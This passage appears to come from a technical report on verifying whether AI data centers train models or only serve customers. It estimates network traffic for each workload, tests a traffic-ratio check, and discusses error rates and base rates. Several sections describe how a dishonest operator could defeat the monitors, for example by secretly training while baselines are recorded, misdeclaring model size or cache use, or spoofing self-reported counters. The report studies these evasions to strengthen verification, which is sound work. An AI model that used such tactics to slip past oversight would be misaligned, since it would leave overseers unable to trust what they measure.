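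A model with 12 billion weights is small by current standards, and nobody has published a comparable run at the frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reviews evidence that the method works better as models grow, which makes frontier use plausible. But larger models require more data to be sent. Microsoft says its network could support models with hundreds of trillions of weights. At 100 trillion weights and ten seconds per step, synchronizing every 500 steps would send an average of 40 GB per second, as much as the site would send if it streamed chat (own calculation).

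Fine-tuning can need far less traffic. LoRA, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention as a possible way around traffic limits, trains only a small fraction of a model's weights. If that fraction were 1%, two sites would need 1.3 GB per second to exchange updates at every step, or less than 3 MB per second to exchange them every 500 steps (own calculation).

Low-communication training can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. Douillard and colleagues simulated a daily cycle in which a run always had four groups of chips and sometimes borrowed up to twelve more. With the most borrowing, training took 62% of the original time. A company could use its serving chips this way at night. Training traffic would then rise as customer traffic fell, which would blur the daily rhythm that makes serving recognizable.

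### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program or another model scores the result. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe reinforcement learning as a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training, but they don't estimate the share of each.

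If rollouts, scoring and weight updates all happen at the site, almost no data has to enter or leave it. The 100,000 GPUs could generate 200 million tokens per second without sending any out. Measurements of the chips might show mostly inference even though the external connection carried no customer traffic. Low external traffic therefore doesn't show whether the site is running reinforcement learning, conventional training, or inference for the company's own use.

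Agents complicate this because their tasks often involve other computers. A coding agent practices in a test environment, a machine where it can run commands and a program can check its work. The operator may run these environments on the site's own processors or rent them from another company. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, coding agents took in about three new tokens for every token they generated. At that ratio and four bytes of plain text per token, remote environments for the entire site would send it about 2.4 GB per second and receive up to 0.8 GB per second from it (own calculation). The second figure is a maximum because the model's reasoning can stay at the site.

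The format affects traffic here as much as it does for customers. If the agent software runs in the remote environment and calls the model through the ordinary streaming interface, the site sends out the same 200 bytes per token as it would to a paying user. A site that does only reinforcement learning could then send out 40 GB per second. This could happen without fraud, because running the software remotely is a reasonable choice.

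Training agents to search the web creates a different traffic pattern. If each agent requests one page for every 2,000 tokens it generates, and the average page is 20 kB, the site would make 100,000 requests and receive 2 GB per second (own calculation). Many websites would probably block traffic at this rate, which amounts to 8.6 billion requests a day. A sensible operator would therefore cache popular pages, which would reduce the traffic.

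Rollouts and weight updates can also take place at different sites. The site that generates the rollouts then has to receive new weights regularly and send its results back. With an update every ten minutes, a 671-billion-weight model would create 2.2 GB per second of incoming traffic. If each generated token takes six bytes, enough for its ID and probability, the results would create 1.2 GB per second of outgoing traffic (own calculation). This site is essential to the training run even though it computes no gradients, and its egress is the same as that of a service that sends compact answers to customers.

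### Other inference without customers

Microsoft now counts evaluation, synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning as parts of training. Chips do much the same work for all three as they do when serving customers.

Evaluations need little external traffic. A test with 10,000 questions and 10,000 tokens of reasoning per question produces 100 million tokens, which the site could generate in half a second at full speed. The questions might take up a few megabytes and the scores much less (own calculation). A developer may run thousands of such tests on each new checkpoint and still add very little traffic at the site's boundary.

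Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. At full speed, the site would produce 15 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 3 trained on, in about 21 hours. The text stays on site unless the next model trains elsewhere, in which case exporting it as it is generated takes about 0.8 GB per second before compression (own calculation). A company could also send it later in one large transfer or on hard drives.

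Coding agents for a developer's own staff are harder to classify because the staff usually work outside the data center, so their requests cross its boundary as customers' requests do. If 5,000 employees each ran ten agents, and each agent generated 50 tokens per second, they would need only 1,250 of the 100,000 GPUs. With streaming, however, the site would send them 0.5 GB per second, more than the lowest estimate for a site that uses all its chips to serve customers. Ingress would be about 2.9 GB per second if the agents resent the whole conversation at every step, and 0.03 GB per second if they sent only what was new (own calculation).

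An operator can eliminate nearly all of this traffic by running the agents' software inside the data center, so that employees send only short instructions and receive summaries. For the same work on the chips, internal inference may therefore create as much traffic per chip as serving customers does, or practically none.

### Expected traffic for each workload

The table compares average traffic for a site with 100,000 GPUs. Unless otherwise noted, it assumes a model with 671 billion weights at two bytes each, training steps of ten seconds and runs of 90 days. The estimates for rollouts and synthetic data assume all the GPUs generate text at full speed. The row for customers assumes 15 input tokens per output token and two to four bytes per token. All figures were calculated for this report.

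| Workload | Ingress (GB/s) | Egress (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, for comparison | 6–12 | 0.4–40 |
| Training at one site, 15 trillion tokens of text | 0.008 | near zero |
| Training at one site, 10 PB of video | 1.3 | near zero |
| Off-site checkpoint copies, daily to hourly | near zero | 0.05–1.1 |
| Training across two sites, exchange at every step | 134 | 134 |
| Training across two sites, exchange every 24 steps | 5.6 | 5.6 |
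| Training across two sites, exchange every 500 steps | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Reinforcement learning entirely on site | near zero | near zero |
| Reinforcement learning with remote test environments, plain text | 2.4 | up to 0.8 |
| Rollouts for a training run at another site | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Evaluations on site | near zero | near zero |
| Synthetic data for another site | near zero | 0.8 |
| Coding agents for 5,000 employees | 0.03–2.9 | 0.5 |

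## The ratio of external to internal traffic as a test

External traffic alone cannot separate these workloads, because an honest chat service and a training run across two sites can both send out several gigabytes per second. Dividing by internal traffic might help. A larger site should have more of both kinds of traffic, so the ratio corrects for size. In full, it is:

external-to-internal ratio = (ingress + egress) ÷ east-west bytes

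Each internal transfer counts once. The ratios are tiny, so they are easier to express as external bytes per internal megabyte. A site that exchanges 50 GB per second with the outside world and one million GB per second among its own machines has a ratio of 50 bytes per MB. A verifier would pick a threshold, accept sites above it as serving, and investigate sites below it.

The ratio depends on the measurement period. An operator can load a text data set in under two hours and then train on it for months, so a measurement that starts a day after loading may give a ratio close to zero.

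### Which links count as internal

AI chips exchange data within a server, between servers, and between larger groups of servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each GPU in the cluster DeepSeek used to train and serve V3 can in practice send about 160 GB per second within a server and about 40 GB per second between servers. A verifier who counts both kinds of link could measure several times more internal traffic, and so get a lower ratio, than one who counts only links between servers, even though the chips do the same work.

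Sources also define the numerator differently. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on AI networking, uses "north-south" for traffic that connects a training cluster with storage, external services and control software. Much of that traffic never leaves the building. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* places the "north-south uplink" at the edge of each pod, which in its example is a single rack of 72 GPUs. A verifier who treated a north-south figure from either source as a site's external traffic could be badly wrong.

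The size of the model changes the ratio too. A model that fits on one GPU can answer customers with almost no internal traffic, so its ratio is very high. Training a small model on one GPU also produces a very high ratio if the operator streams in the data. A threshold that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

Internal traffic is also harder to measure than external traffic. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, considers taps most practical on a data center's external links, where bandwidth is low and the equipment would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price. Taps on internal links would probably need to be rolled out gradually.

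### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

The best published evidence concerns traffic between groups of chips, or pods, within a site. Scher and Thiergart set a cap of one megabit per second (125 kB per second) for each pod, which they chose to be high enough for inference. They estimate that a pod that only reads prompts needs about 85 kB per second.

The cap also has to block training that uses far less traffic than usual. Assuming a determined operator could compress the gradients a hundredfold and exchange them a hundred times less often, the requirement would fall from 131 GB to 13.1 MB per second. The cap still slows this training by a factor of about 100.

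The gap between training and inference is narrower for pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results for every token to the next pod. These results are much smaller than a full set of gradients, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that sending them still takes at least 1,000 times the bandwidth of the tokens themselves. In their example, an operator trains a very deep, narrow model across 128 pods under the cap. The run processes 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million for Meta's training of Llama.

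Such a cap also causes problems for honest operators, because loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that occasionally restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours.

### The two-node experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of this mechanism and tried to defeat it. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, connected by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A program on each server counted the bytes and packets that crossed the link and the bytes that moved within the server, and reported these counts every 15 seconds. The main comparison uses five-minute averages.

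For the forbidden activity, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mixtral with 3.7 billion weights across all four GPUs. Each GPU stored only part of the model, so the GPUs had to collect weights from one another on every pass and then exchange gradients. Traffic between the nodes averaged about 1 GB per second in one comparison and 2 to 3 GB per second in another.

For the permitted activity, they ran Llama 2 70B, which generated answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Traffic between the nodes was about 10 kB per second, with brief spikes as requests arrived, so training needed roughly 100,000 times as much. Image generation came closest to training, with peaks of about 700 kB per second.

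Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 MB per second. As a hard cap, it would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. As an alarm, it would flag sustained traffic above that rate, and a separate rule would flag more than 2 GB in an hour.

To test whether an operator could hide training, they also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, synchronizing the nodes only once every 500 steps. Total traffic between nodes fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The continuous stream became occasional bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second, with no traffic in between, but the bursts were still far above the limit.

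Spreading the bursts out would probably not have kept the traffic under the limit. At 2 GB per second, the ordinary run would take about 83 minutes to move 10 TB. If the DiLoCo run lasted equally long, its 100 GB would average 20 MB per second, or 20 times the limit (own calculation). The operator would have to synchronize much less often, compress the updates heavily, or train much more slowly.

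The hourly rule of two gigabytes allows an average of only 0.56 MB per second, so an image service that sustained its peak of 700 kB per second would break the rule despite staying under the 1 MB limit (own calculation). Loading a model also exceeds the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts.

They acknowledge the test's weaknesses. Four GPUs running small models do not represent a production cluster well, and their setup left out common techniques such as caching. They did not test reinforcement learning, LoRA or non-AI work. They chose the thresholds largely by looking at graphs. An operator could time short bursts to fall between the 15-second samples, at least until the bursts became detectable in the hourly total. The monitoring program also runs on the prover's own machines, and they call this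 version "trivially spoofable".

Another limitation, which matters more for the external-to-internal ratio, is that the 70-billion-weight model fit on a single node, so none of the traffic between its parts crossed the link used in the experiment's comparison. If the operator had split the model between nodes, every token's intermediate results would have crossed that link. For a model as wide as DeepSeek-V3, these results take up about 14 kB per token at each crossing, compared with two to four bytes for the token itself (own calculation).

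The experiment is good evidence that groups of chips that each hold a whole model need to exchange far more traffic during ordinary training than during inference. The monitor did not separately record what customers sent and received, so the results provide no evidence about external traffic and cannot be used to calculate an external-to-internal ratio.

### Internal traffic in a large sparse model

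Many of the largest models are sparse and too big for one server. In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The operator spreads the experts over many GPUs. In each of these layers, the token's intermediate results must travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the experts' results must travel back.

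DeepSeek has published enough detail to estimate this traffic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. It represents each token as 7,168 numbers. Every token goes to eight of 256 routed experts and to one shared expert, which processes all tokens. Each number takes one byte on the way to an expert and two on the way back. When the model generates an answer, each token therefore creates:

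58 layers × 9 experts × 7,168 numbers × 3 bytes = 11.2 MB

Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for a single layer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) also counts 58 layers with experts, and so 116 rounds of communication each time the model processes a batch. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) treats the outgoing and returning data as about the same size. With eight routed experts and two bytes per number in both directions, the total would be 13.3 MB per token (own calculation). An estimate of roughly 10 MB per token seems sound.

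Training requires a backward pass, in which gradients travel back through the same experts. If every GPU keeps its own copy of the shared expert, only the eight routed experts create traffic, and the total for both passes is 20 MB per token (own calculation). This is less than twice the traffic of generating an answer.

Gradient traffic, which is central to the argument for pod limits, adds little to this total. DeepSeek-V3 trained on batches of 15,360 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens per step. A full set of gradients is 1.34 TB. Because several groups of GPUs hold copies of the same weights, the GPUs may have to move more than this at every step, but even ten times as much would add only about 0.2 MB per token, or 1% (own calculation).

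Inference and training also generate similar amounts of internal traffic per second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a server with eight H100 GPUs generated 22,300 tokens per second. At 11.2 MB per token, each GPU would account for about 31 GB of internal traffic per second. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours to train on a trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second per GPU. At 20 MB per token, that is also about 31 GB per second (own calculation). The exact match is a coincidence, since the hardware and software differed, but it shows that internal traffic may reveal little about the workload.

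### How the choice of links changes the comparison

The choice of links is especially important with DeepSeek's software. During training, it sends one copy of a token over the network to each of at most four servers, which then forward it to the right GPUs. While generating answers, it sends a separate copy to every expert over the network between servers, because this reduces delays.

The table shows internal traffic per token under three ways of counting. All figures are own calculations from the published design.

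| Internal links | Generating an answer | Training |
|---|---|---|
| All transfers to and from experts, counted once for each expert | 11.2 MB | 20 MB |
| Links between servers only | about 11 MB | up to 10 MB |
| Links between complete copies of the model | a few bytes | 0.04–0.09 MB |

If the verifier counts only links between servers, generating an answer creates slightly more internal traffic than training does. The familiar pattern of training needing far more traffic appears only in the last row, where the boundary encloses a complete copy of the model and gradients make up most of the traffic that crosses it.

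That boundary can be hard to draw. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating answers consists of 320 GPUs, too many to fit in a pod of 128. An operator could reorganize its service to fit, and LMSYS ran the same model on 96 GPUs. But DeepSeek also uses separate servers to read prompts, and these must pass on a cache of intermediate results, which Zhao and colleagues put at about 70 kB per token. If the prompt servers were outside the pod, a cap of one megabit per second would let through the cache for fewer than two prompt tokens per second (own calculation).

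### What the ratio measures

The next table combines the earlier figures for bytes per token with the internal traffic to and from experts. We assume that training text takes four bytes per token and arrives during the measurement period.

| Workload | External bytes | Internal traffic | Ratio (bytes per MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, per token | 4 | 20 MB | 0.2 |
| Answers as compact token codes, per token | 2 | 11.2 MB | 0.2 |
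| Answers as plain text, per token | 4 | 11.2 MB | 0.4 |
| Streamed answers, per token | 200 | 11.2 MB | 18 |
| Streamed answers with 15 new prompt tokens per output token | 260 | 180 MB | 1.4 |
| Streamed answers with 15 cached prompt tokens per output token | 260 | 11.2 MB | 23 |

*Own calculation. The last two rows give totals for one output token and its share of the prompt.*

For a model of this kind, the ratio depends mostly on packaging. Reducing the packaging from 200 bytes to two lowers the ratio a hundredfold, while switching from plain-text serving to training changes it less than twofold. As a result, the ratio for serving is about 90 times that for training with ordinary streaming, but nearly the same with compact packaging.

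Prompts distort the ratio further. If the chips process 15 new prompt tokens for every token they generate, all 16 create internal traffic, and the ratio for streamed answers falls to only seven times the ratio for training. If the site has already cached its work on those prompts, the ratio rises by a factor of 16. A verifier can't tell from the two traffic totals whether the prompts were new or cached.

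A training run on data already at the site would have a ratio near zero, so the test would distinguish it from any real service. But the verifier could make that distinction from the external traffic alone, without measuring internal links. Other activity could also easily raise a training run's ratio to that of a service. If 100,000 GPUs trained at DeepSeek's speed and the operator copied a checkpoint off site every hour, the copies alone would give a ratio of about 0.4, the same as plain-text answers (own calculation).

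If training across two sites sends 134 GB per second in each direction, as estimated earlier, the ratio would be about 87 bytes per MB, nearly five times that of a streaming service (own calculation).

New designs will change these figures again. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as V3, that sends each token to only six routed experts and one shared expert. For layers of the same width, generating a token would create 22% less internal traffic per layer than in V3, so the ratio would rise by almost 30% without any change in the service (own calculation). A verifier would therefore have to know the model's architecture to set a threshold, but measuring traffic was appealing partly because it would not require access to such details.

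### Known error rates

In this test, a false positive is an honest serving site that falls below the threshold, and a false negative is a site that trains and still passes. Batch jobs and short answers would cause false positives. Training across several sites would cause false negatives, as would training at a site that also runs a busy chat service.

Nobody has published a measured error rate for the external-to-internal ratio. The closest published tests use other signals. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine built-in readings from Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use and the traffic between each GPU and its host computer. Their classifier recognized 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs. When they disguised training in ways the classifier had not seen, accuracy on the hardest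 cases was between 43% and 87%.

Electrical current gives similar results. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads on an Nvidia H200. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that their classifier identified training with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar model families.

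Kimpson instead recorded the current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The method caught at least 99.9% of five-second samples of training and raised false alarms on 0.6% of samples in which the GPU was generating text. The test used a single GPU and a model with only 168 million weights, so the results may not carry over to a frontier service.

Kimpson also found a way for such a test to fail unnoticed. The method sets its threshold from recordings of permitted work, and an operator could secretly train while the verifier is recording. Adding 18 samples of training to 340 legitimate ones reduced detection of one hidden training run to zero, and the monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work. The traffic ratio has a similar weakness, because an operator could send unusually compact answers while the verifier sets the threshold, then return to normal streaming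 and have room to train.

All three studies monitor individual GPUs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the power use of an entire site and compares a site with one dominant training run to the same site after inference has replaced that run. Smaller training jobs continue in both cases. This setup is better for testing the traffic ratio than comparing pure training with pure serving, because a dishonest operator would probably keep some customers.

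The ratio would work poorly in such a comparison. Suppose a site streams answers from 100,000 GPUs, at 2,000 tokens per second each. Its ratio is 18 bytes per MB. If half the GPUs switch to training at DeepSeek's speed, the ratio falls to about 7.5. If an honest operator starts putting ten tokens in each record, its ratio falls further, to about 2.3 (own calculation). A threshold low enough to accept the honest operator would also accept the site that uses half its GPUs for training.

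### Why base rates matter

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. The probability that a flagged site is really training depends on how common violations are:

probability of training after a flag = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of sites that secretly train, d is the share of those that the test flags, and f is the share of honest sites that it flags.

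Suppose 1,000 sites claim that they only serve customers, 2% of them secretly train models, and the test flags 90% of the violators and 5% of the honest sites. These figures are all assumptions, and the last two probably overstate the test's accuracy.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly training | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged sites (27%) are training. A government that treated every flag as proof of a violation would accuse nearly three honest operators for each dishonest one. A pass is more informative, since only 0.2% of the sites that pass are training.

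That reassurance depends heavily on the assumed 90% detection rate. If most violators also run a streaming chat service and the test catches only 30% of them, 14 of the 20 pass. The probability that a site is training would then fall only from 2% to 1.5% once it passes, so the verifier would learn almost nothing.

Repeating the measurement does not solve the problem of false alarms, because an honest site that sends compact answers one day will send them the next, and the test will flag it both times. If the results were independent, a second flag would raise the probability of training from 27% to 87% (own calculation). The second check would need to use a different kind of evidence, such as power use or the content of the requests.

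Continuous monitoring of individual chips also has a base-rate problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour (own calculation).

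## Estimating how much of a site's computing the traffic explains

If a site serves customers with half of its chips and trains a model on the other half, its customer traffic, however heavy, is evidence only of the serving. To rule out training, a verifier has to account for all the chips that could be doing it.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies report how they divide their computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and external inference. Third-party auditors would check that the computing they can see is divided as reported and that the company has no hidden computing. External traffic can help auditors check the reported division at a known site, but it cannot reveal a hidden site.

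### From bytes to chips

The share of a site's capacity that customer traffic can account for is:

explained share = (bytes per second ÷ bytes per token) ÷ (chips × tokens per second per chip)

Suppose a verifier measures 8 GB per second of egress at a site with 100,000 GPUs that can each generate 2,000 tokens per second, or 200 million in total. If each token takes 200 bytes, customers are receiving 40 million tokens per second, which explains 20% of capacity. If each token takes 20 bytes, they are receiving 400 million, or 200% of capacity, which is impossible.

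An impossible result shows that at least one input is wrong. The answers may take more bytes than the operator declared, the chips may be faster than the verifier assumed, or some of the traffic may not be answers. If the capacity is right and all the traffic is answers, each token must take at least 40 bytes on average. The share would be 100% at 40 bytes per token and 9% at the 440 bytes that Bouazizi measured for some streamed answers. From the reading alone, the verifier can therefore conclude only that the share is between 9% and 100%.

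| Bytes per token | Tokens per second | Explained share |
|---|---|---|
| 440 (highest measured for streaming) | 18 million | 9% |
| 223 (one token per record, full count) | 36 million | 18% |
| 200 (one token per record, rounded) | 40 million | 20% |
| 102 (half streamed, half in complete answers) | 78 million | 39% |
| 40 | 200 million | 100% |
| 26 (ten tokens per record) | 308 million | 154%, impossible |
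| 20 | 400 million | 200%, impossible |

*Own calculation for 8 GB per second of egress and a capacity of 200 million tokens per second.*

Knowing the format greatly narrows the range. If the verifier knows that the service streams one token per record, the share must be about 18% to 20%. But many services offer both streamed and complete answers. If half of the tokens leave in complete answers, at about 4.5 bytes each, the share doubles to 39%. The verifier therefore needs to know what fraction of the tokens leaves in each format.

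The formula also treats every outgoing byte as part of an answer, so traffic to the operator's other sites has to be subtracted first. A verifier who mistook the 5.6 GB per second in the earlier two-site training example for streamed text would conclude that serving explained 14% of the site's capacity (own calculation).

Even a precise estimate can leave much of a site's computing unexplained. If traffic explains 20% of the computing at a site with 100,000 GPUs, 80,000 GPUs remain unexplained. If those were H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 68 days at the rate Heim and colleagues estimate (own calculation).

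### How many tokens the chips can generate

The capacity of 2,000 tokens per second per GPU is as uncertain as the format. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 10,000, which would reduce the explained share in the example from 20% to 4%.

Part of the difference comes from how the operator runs the service. A GPU that handles many requests together generates more tokens in total, but each user receives them more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a collection of benchmark reports, describes a configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. The 40 million tokens per second in the example would explain 7% of capacity at the slow setting and 200% at the fast one (own calculation). Some companies sell fast modes at a premium, so an honest operator could use many chips to produce little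 traffic.

The type of chip matters too. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI325X*, an Nvidia GB200 handled 7,073 tokens per second and an AMD MI325X handled 636 when both ran the same model at the same speed per user.

Some benchmarks count prompt tokens as well as generated ones. SemiAnalysis lists one eight-GPU server at 160 total tokens per second per GPU. That server sends a single user 340 tokens per second, or about 43 per GPU (own calculation), so the rest of the 160 are presumably prompt tokens. Using 160 instead of 43 as the capacity per GPU would make the share of computing explained by the traffic almost four times too low.

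Larger models generally generate fewer tokens per chip. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes one current model, Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights do not fit on a single server with Nvidia B200 GPUs. It also reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. For a sparse model like this, a verifier needs both numbers, because the total determines how many chips are needed to hold the model and the smaller number largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

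If the site runs a larger model than the verifier assumes, the estimated share of computing that the traffic explains will be too low. A dishonest operator would want the estimate to be too high, and could declare a large, slow model while serving customers with a small one that runs ten times as fast. The traffic would then appear to need all of the site's chips when it needed only a tenth of them.

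### A test on DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek has published enough about its service to test the formula. According to a statement that Atlas Cloud reproduces, the service generated 168 billion tokens over 24 hours in February 2025, using an average of 226.75 servers with eight GPUs each. That is about 1,070 tokens per second per GPU. A verifier who assumed a rate of 2,000 would conclude that customer traffic explained only 54% of these GPUs, even though all of them were assigned to serving (own calculation).

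Prompts account for much of the gap. The service received 608 billion prompt tokens that day. It found 56.3% of them in its cache and had to process the other 266 billion on separate GPUs.

The number of servers also changed during the day. It peaked at 278, so on average 18% of the peak capacity was not serving customers. DeepSeek says it runs inference on fewer servers at night and uses the freed servers for research and training. If a site consisted of just those 278 servers, the formula would explain 44% of its capacity, although 82% was assigned to serving on average. That error of 38 percentage points would be about twice the non-serving share that the verifier was trying to find (own calculation).

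### Work that leaves little traffic

How much prompts slow generation depends on how many of their tokens are new rather than cached. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports tests of the older DeepSeek-R1 in which each GPU processed 22,476 tokens per second when it only read prompts. When each request had about 2,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 answer tokens, each GPU generated 3,072 answer tokens per second. If reading and generating share the GPU's time, a service with 15 new prompt tokens for each answer token would generate about 1,100 answer tokens per second on each GPU. If a cache supplied 95% of those prompt tokens, the rate would be about 3,700 (own calculation).

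Ignoring prompts therefore makes the explained share too low. Counting every incoming prompt token as new work can cause a much larger error in the other direction, especially with coding agents. In the sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, the median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* gives an example of a late request in such a session, in which the cache supplies 234,900 tokens and the model processes only 1,600 new ones and generates 390. A verifier who assumed that the whole prompt was new would overstate the work of reading it almost 150-fold (own calculation). Quilici and colleagues say that agents now dominate production traffic, so this is no longer a special case. This error also gives a dishonest operator a reason to deny using a cache.

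Hidden reasoning makes the estimate of the explained share too low. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer. In the guide's example, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the visible answer is only about a seventh of the output.

According to the guide *Thinking*, Anthropic's current models return only an encrypted copy of their reasoning by default. If each token is four bytes of text and the text encoding adds a third, the copy takes about 5.3 bytes per token, and 1,024 tokens of reasoning add about 5.5 kB. A verifier who divided that by 200 bytes per token would count only 27 tokens (own calculation).

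Providers also run models that customers never send requests to directly. Safety classifiers check requests and answers for misuse, and at Anthropic a separate model writes the reasoning summaries that customers can request. A classifier sends customers almost nothing, so leaving it out of the estimate also makes the explained share too low. The error may be small. A classifier that used 5% as many weights per token as the main model, and read everything the main model read or wrote, would add roughly 5% or less to the computing (own calculation).

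### What the verifier can learn

Some of these unknowns are easy to test from outside. A verifier can open an ordinary customer account, send requests, and count the bytes and tokens that come back. The operator would have to declare the rest.

| Unknown | Error in the explained share if the verifier overlooks it | From a declaration | From test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response format | Either direction | Fraction of tokens sent in each format | Bytes per token in each format |
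| Model size and chip speed | Too low if the model is larger or the chips slower than assumed | Model, chip type and settings | Speed for each user |
| Hidden reasoning | Too low | Total reasoning tokens | Reasoning tokens for each answer, if reported |
| Prompts | Too low if ignored, too high if cached prompts count as new | Fraction of prompt tokens from the cache | Whether a repeated prompt gets a faster answer |
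| Spare capacity | None, but idle chips remain unexplained | Number of servers in use each hour | Almost nothing |
| Safety classifiers | Too low | Size of the models and number of chips | Almost nothing |

With each response, OpenAI returns a usage record that lists the number of input, cached input, output and reasoning tokens. A verifier could therefore send a few hundred varied requests and get reasonable average token counts for those kinds of request, but would not learn what mix of requests real customers send. The record is also written by the operator's own software, which could report more reasoning than took place.

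Timing is somewhat harder to fake. An operator can delay a cached answer so that it looks newly processed, but can't easily make a new 100,000-token prompt look cached. It can also send tokens more slowly than the chips generate them, but not faster. Test requests can therefore establish a lower bound on the chips' speed, but a dishonest operator benefits from making the chips look slower than they are.

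In the original example, the tokens that customers visibly received explained 20% of capacity. Correcting for hidden reasoning raises the share to 34%, if 41% of the generated tokens were hidden, as in the Codex sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. Using the 1,070 tokens per second that DeepSeek achieved across all its serving GPUs, instead of 2,000, raises it to 63%. If the operator also keeps as much spare capacity for peak hours as DeepSeek did, serving and its reserve account for about 78% of the site's capacity (own calculation).

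A dishonest operator could claim the same three corrections that an honest one might need. The verifier should calculate the share twice, once with only the corrections it has confirmed and once with all those the operator claims. In this example, the gap between 20% and 78% represents 58,000 GPUs. Even a gap of ten percentage points would represent 10,000 GPUs, enough to complete a run of 10^24 operations in under six days if they were H100s (own calculation). Audited records of what the chips did could narrow the gap.

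The claim of spare capacity is the most troublesome of these, because idle chips are available for training. At a site with 100,000 H100s and DeepSeek's daily pattern, about 18,000 chips would be idle on average, enough for a training run of 10^24 operations every three days (own calculation). Comparing traffic with capacity hour by hour would at least show when those chips were idle.

Cankaya and colleagues use the same reasoning about capacity in their plan to replay recorded requests. If enough checks succeed, the verifier can be confident that the cluster had neither the time nor the free chips for hidden work. They warn that their network device cannot by itself detect computing that stays inside the cluster and sends out only a tiny result. They suggest several additional checks, including "throughput accounting". The share of computing explained by traffic approximates this check from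 outside the site.

### A site without user traffic

If no customer traffic leaves a site, the traffic explains none of the site's computing, but that does not show that the site is training models. The chips could be idle or running inference for the company itself. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that AI accelerators also do work unrelated to AI, such as weather simulation. None of this requires outside users, and an agreement that restricted only large training runs would presumably allow most of it.

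A power meter could show whether the chips were busy, but it might not show what they were doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested three detection rules on five kinds of work that used power much as training does but trained nothing. One was inference with requests that arrived in regular waves, about once a second. Each rule labeled at least 97% of the five-minute traces as training. On real asynchronous training, in which the chips do not all work in step, one rule caught every trace, but the other two caught only 59% and 47%. A verifier who finds a busy site with no users therefore needs evidence from inside it, such as records of the jobs that ran, before accusing the operator of training.

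## Where the traffic can be measured and what encryption leaves visible

All of these estimates assume that a verifier can measure customer traffic. The usefulness of that measurement depends on where the verifier takes it and on how much the operator and its network suppliers cooperate.

### Four places to measure

Capacity is the easiest thing to check. An inspector can count the fibers entering a building and the ports on its outside routers, or estimate them without the operator's help from permits and suppliers' records. This gives an upper limit on traffic, but rarely a useful one. A 100-gigabit link carries at most 12.5 GB per second, which is enough for 31% of the output of the 100,000-GPU site at 200 bytes per token, or 31 times the output at two bytes per token (own calculation). Only a site with almost no outside connection would fail this check, and a large connection may be unused.

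The carriers that connect a site to the internet can keep flow records. According to the network-monitoring company Noction, these records list the source and destination addresses, protocol, byte count and duration of each flow, but not its content. A government can order a carrier on its territory to hand over these records, so the data center's operator need not cooperate or even know. But carriers have no records of traffic on fiber that the operator runs itself. Noction also warns that flow records largely miss traffic between GPUs on the specialized networks many clusters use, so they often can't provide the internal figure for the external-to-internal ratio.

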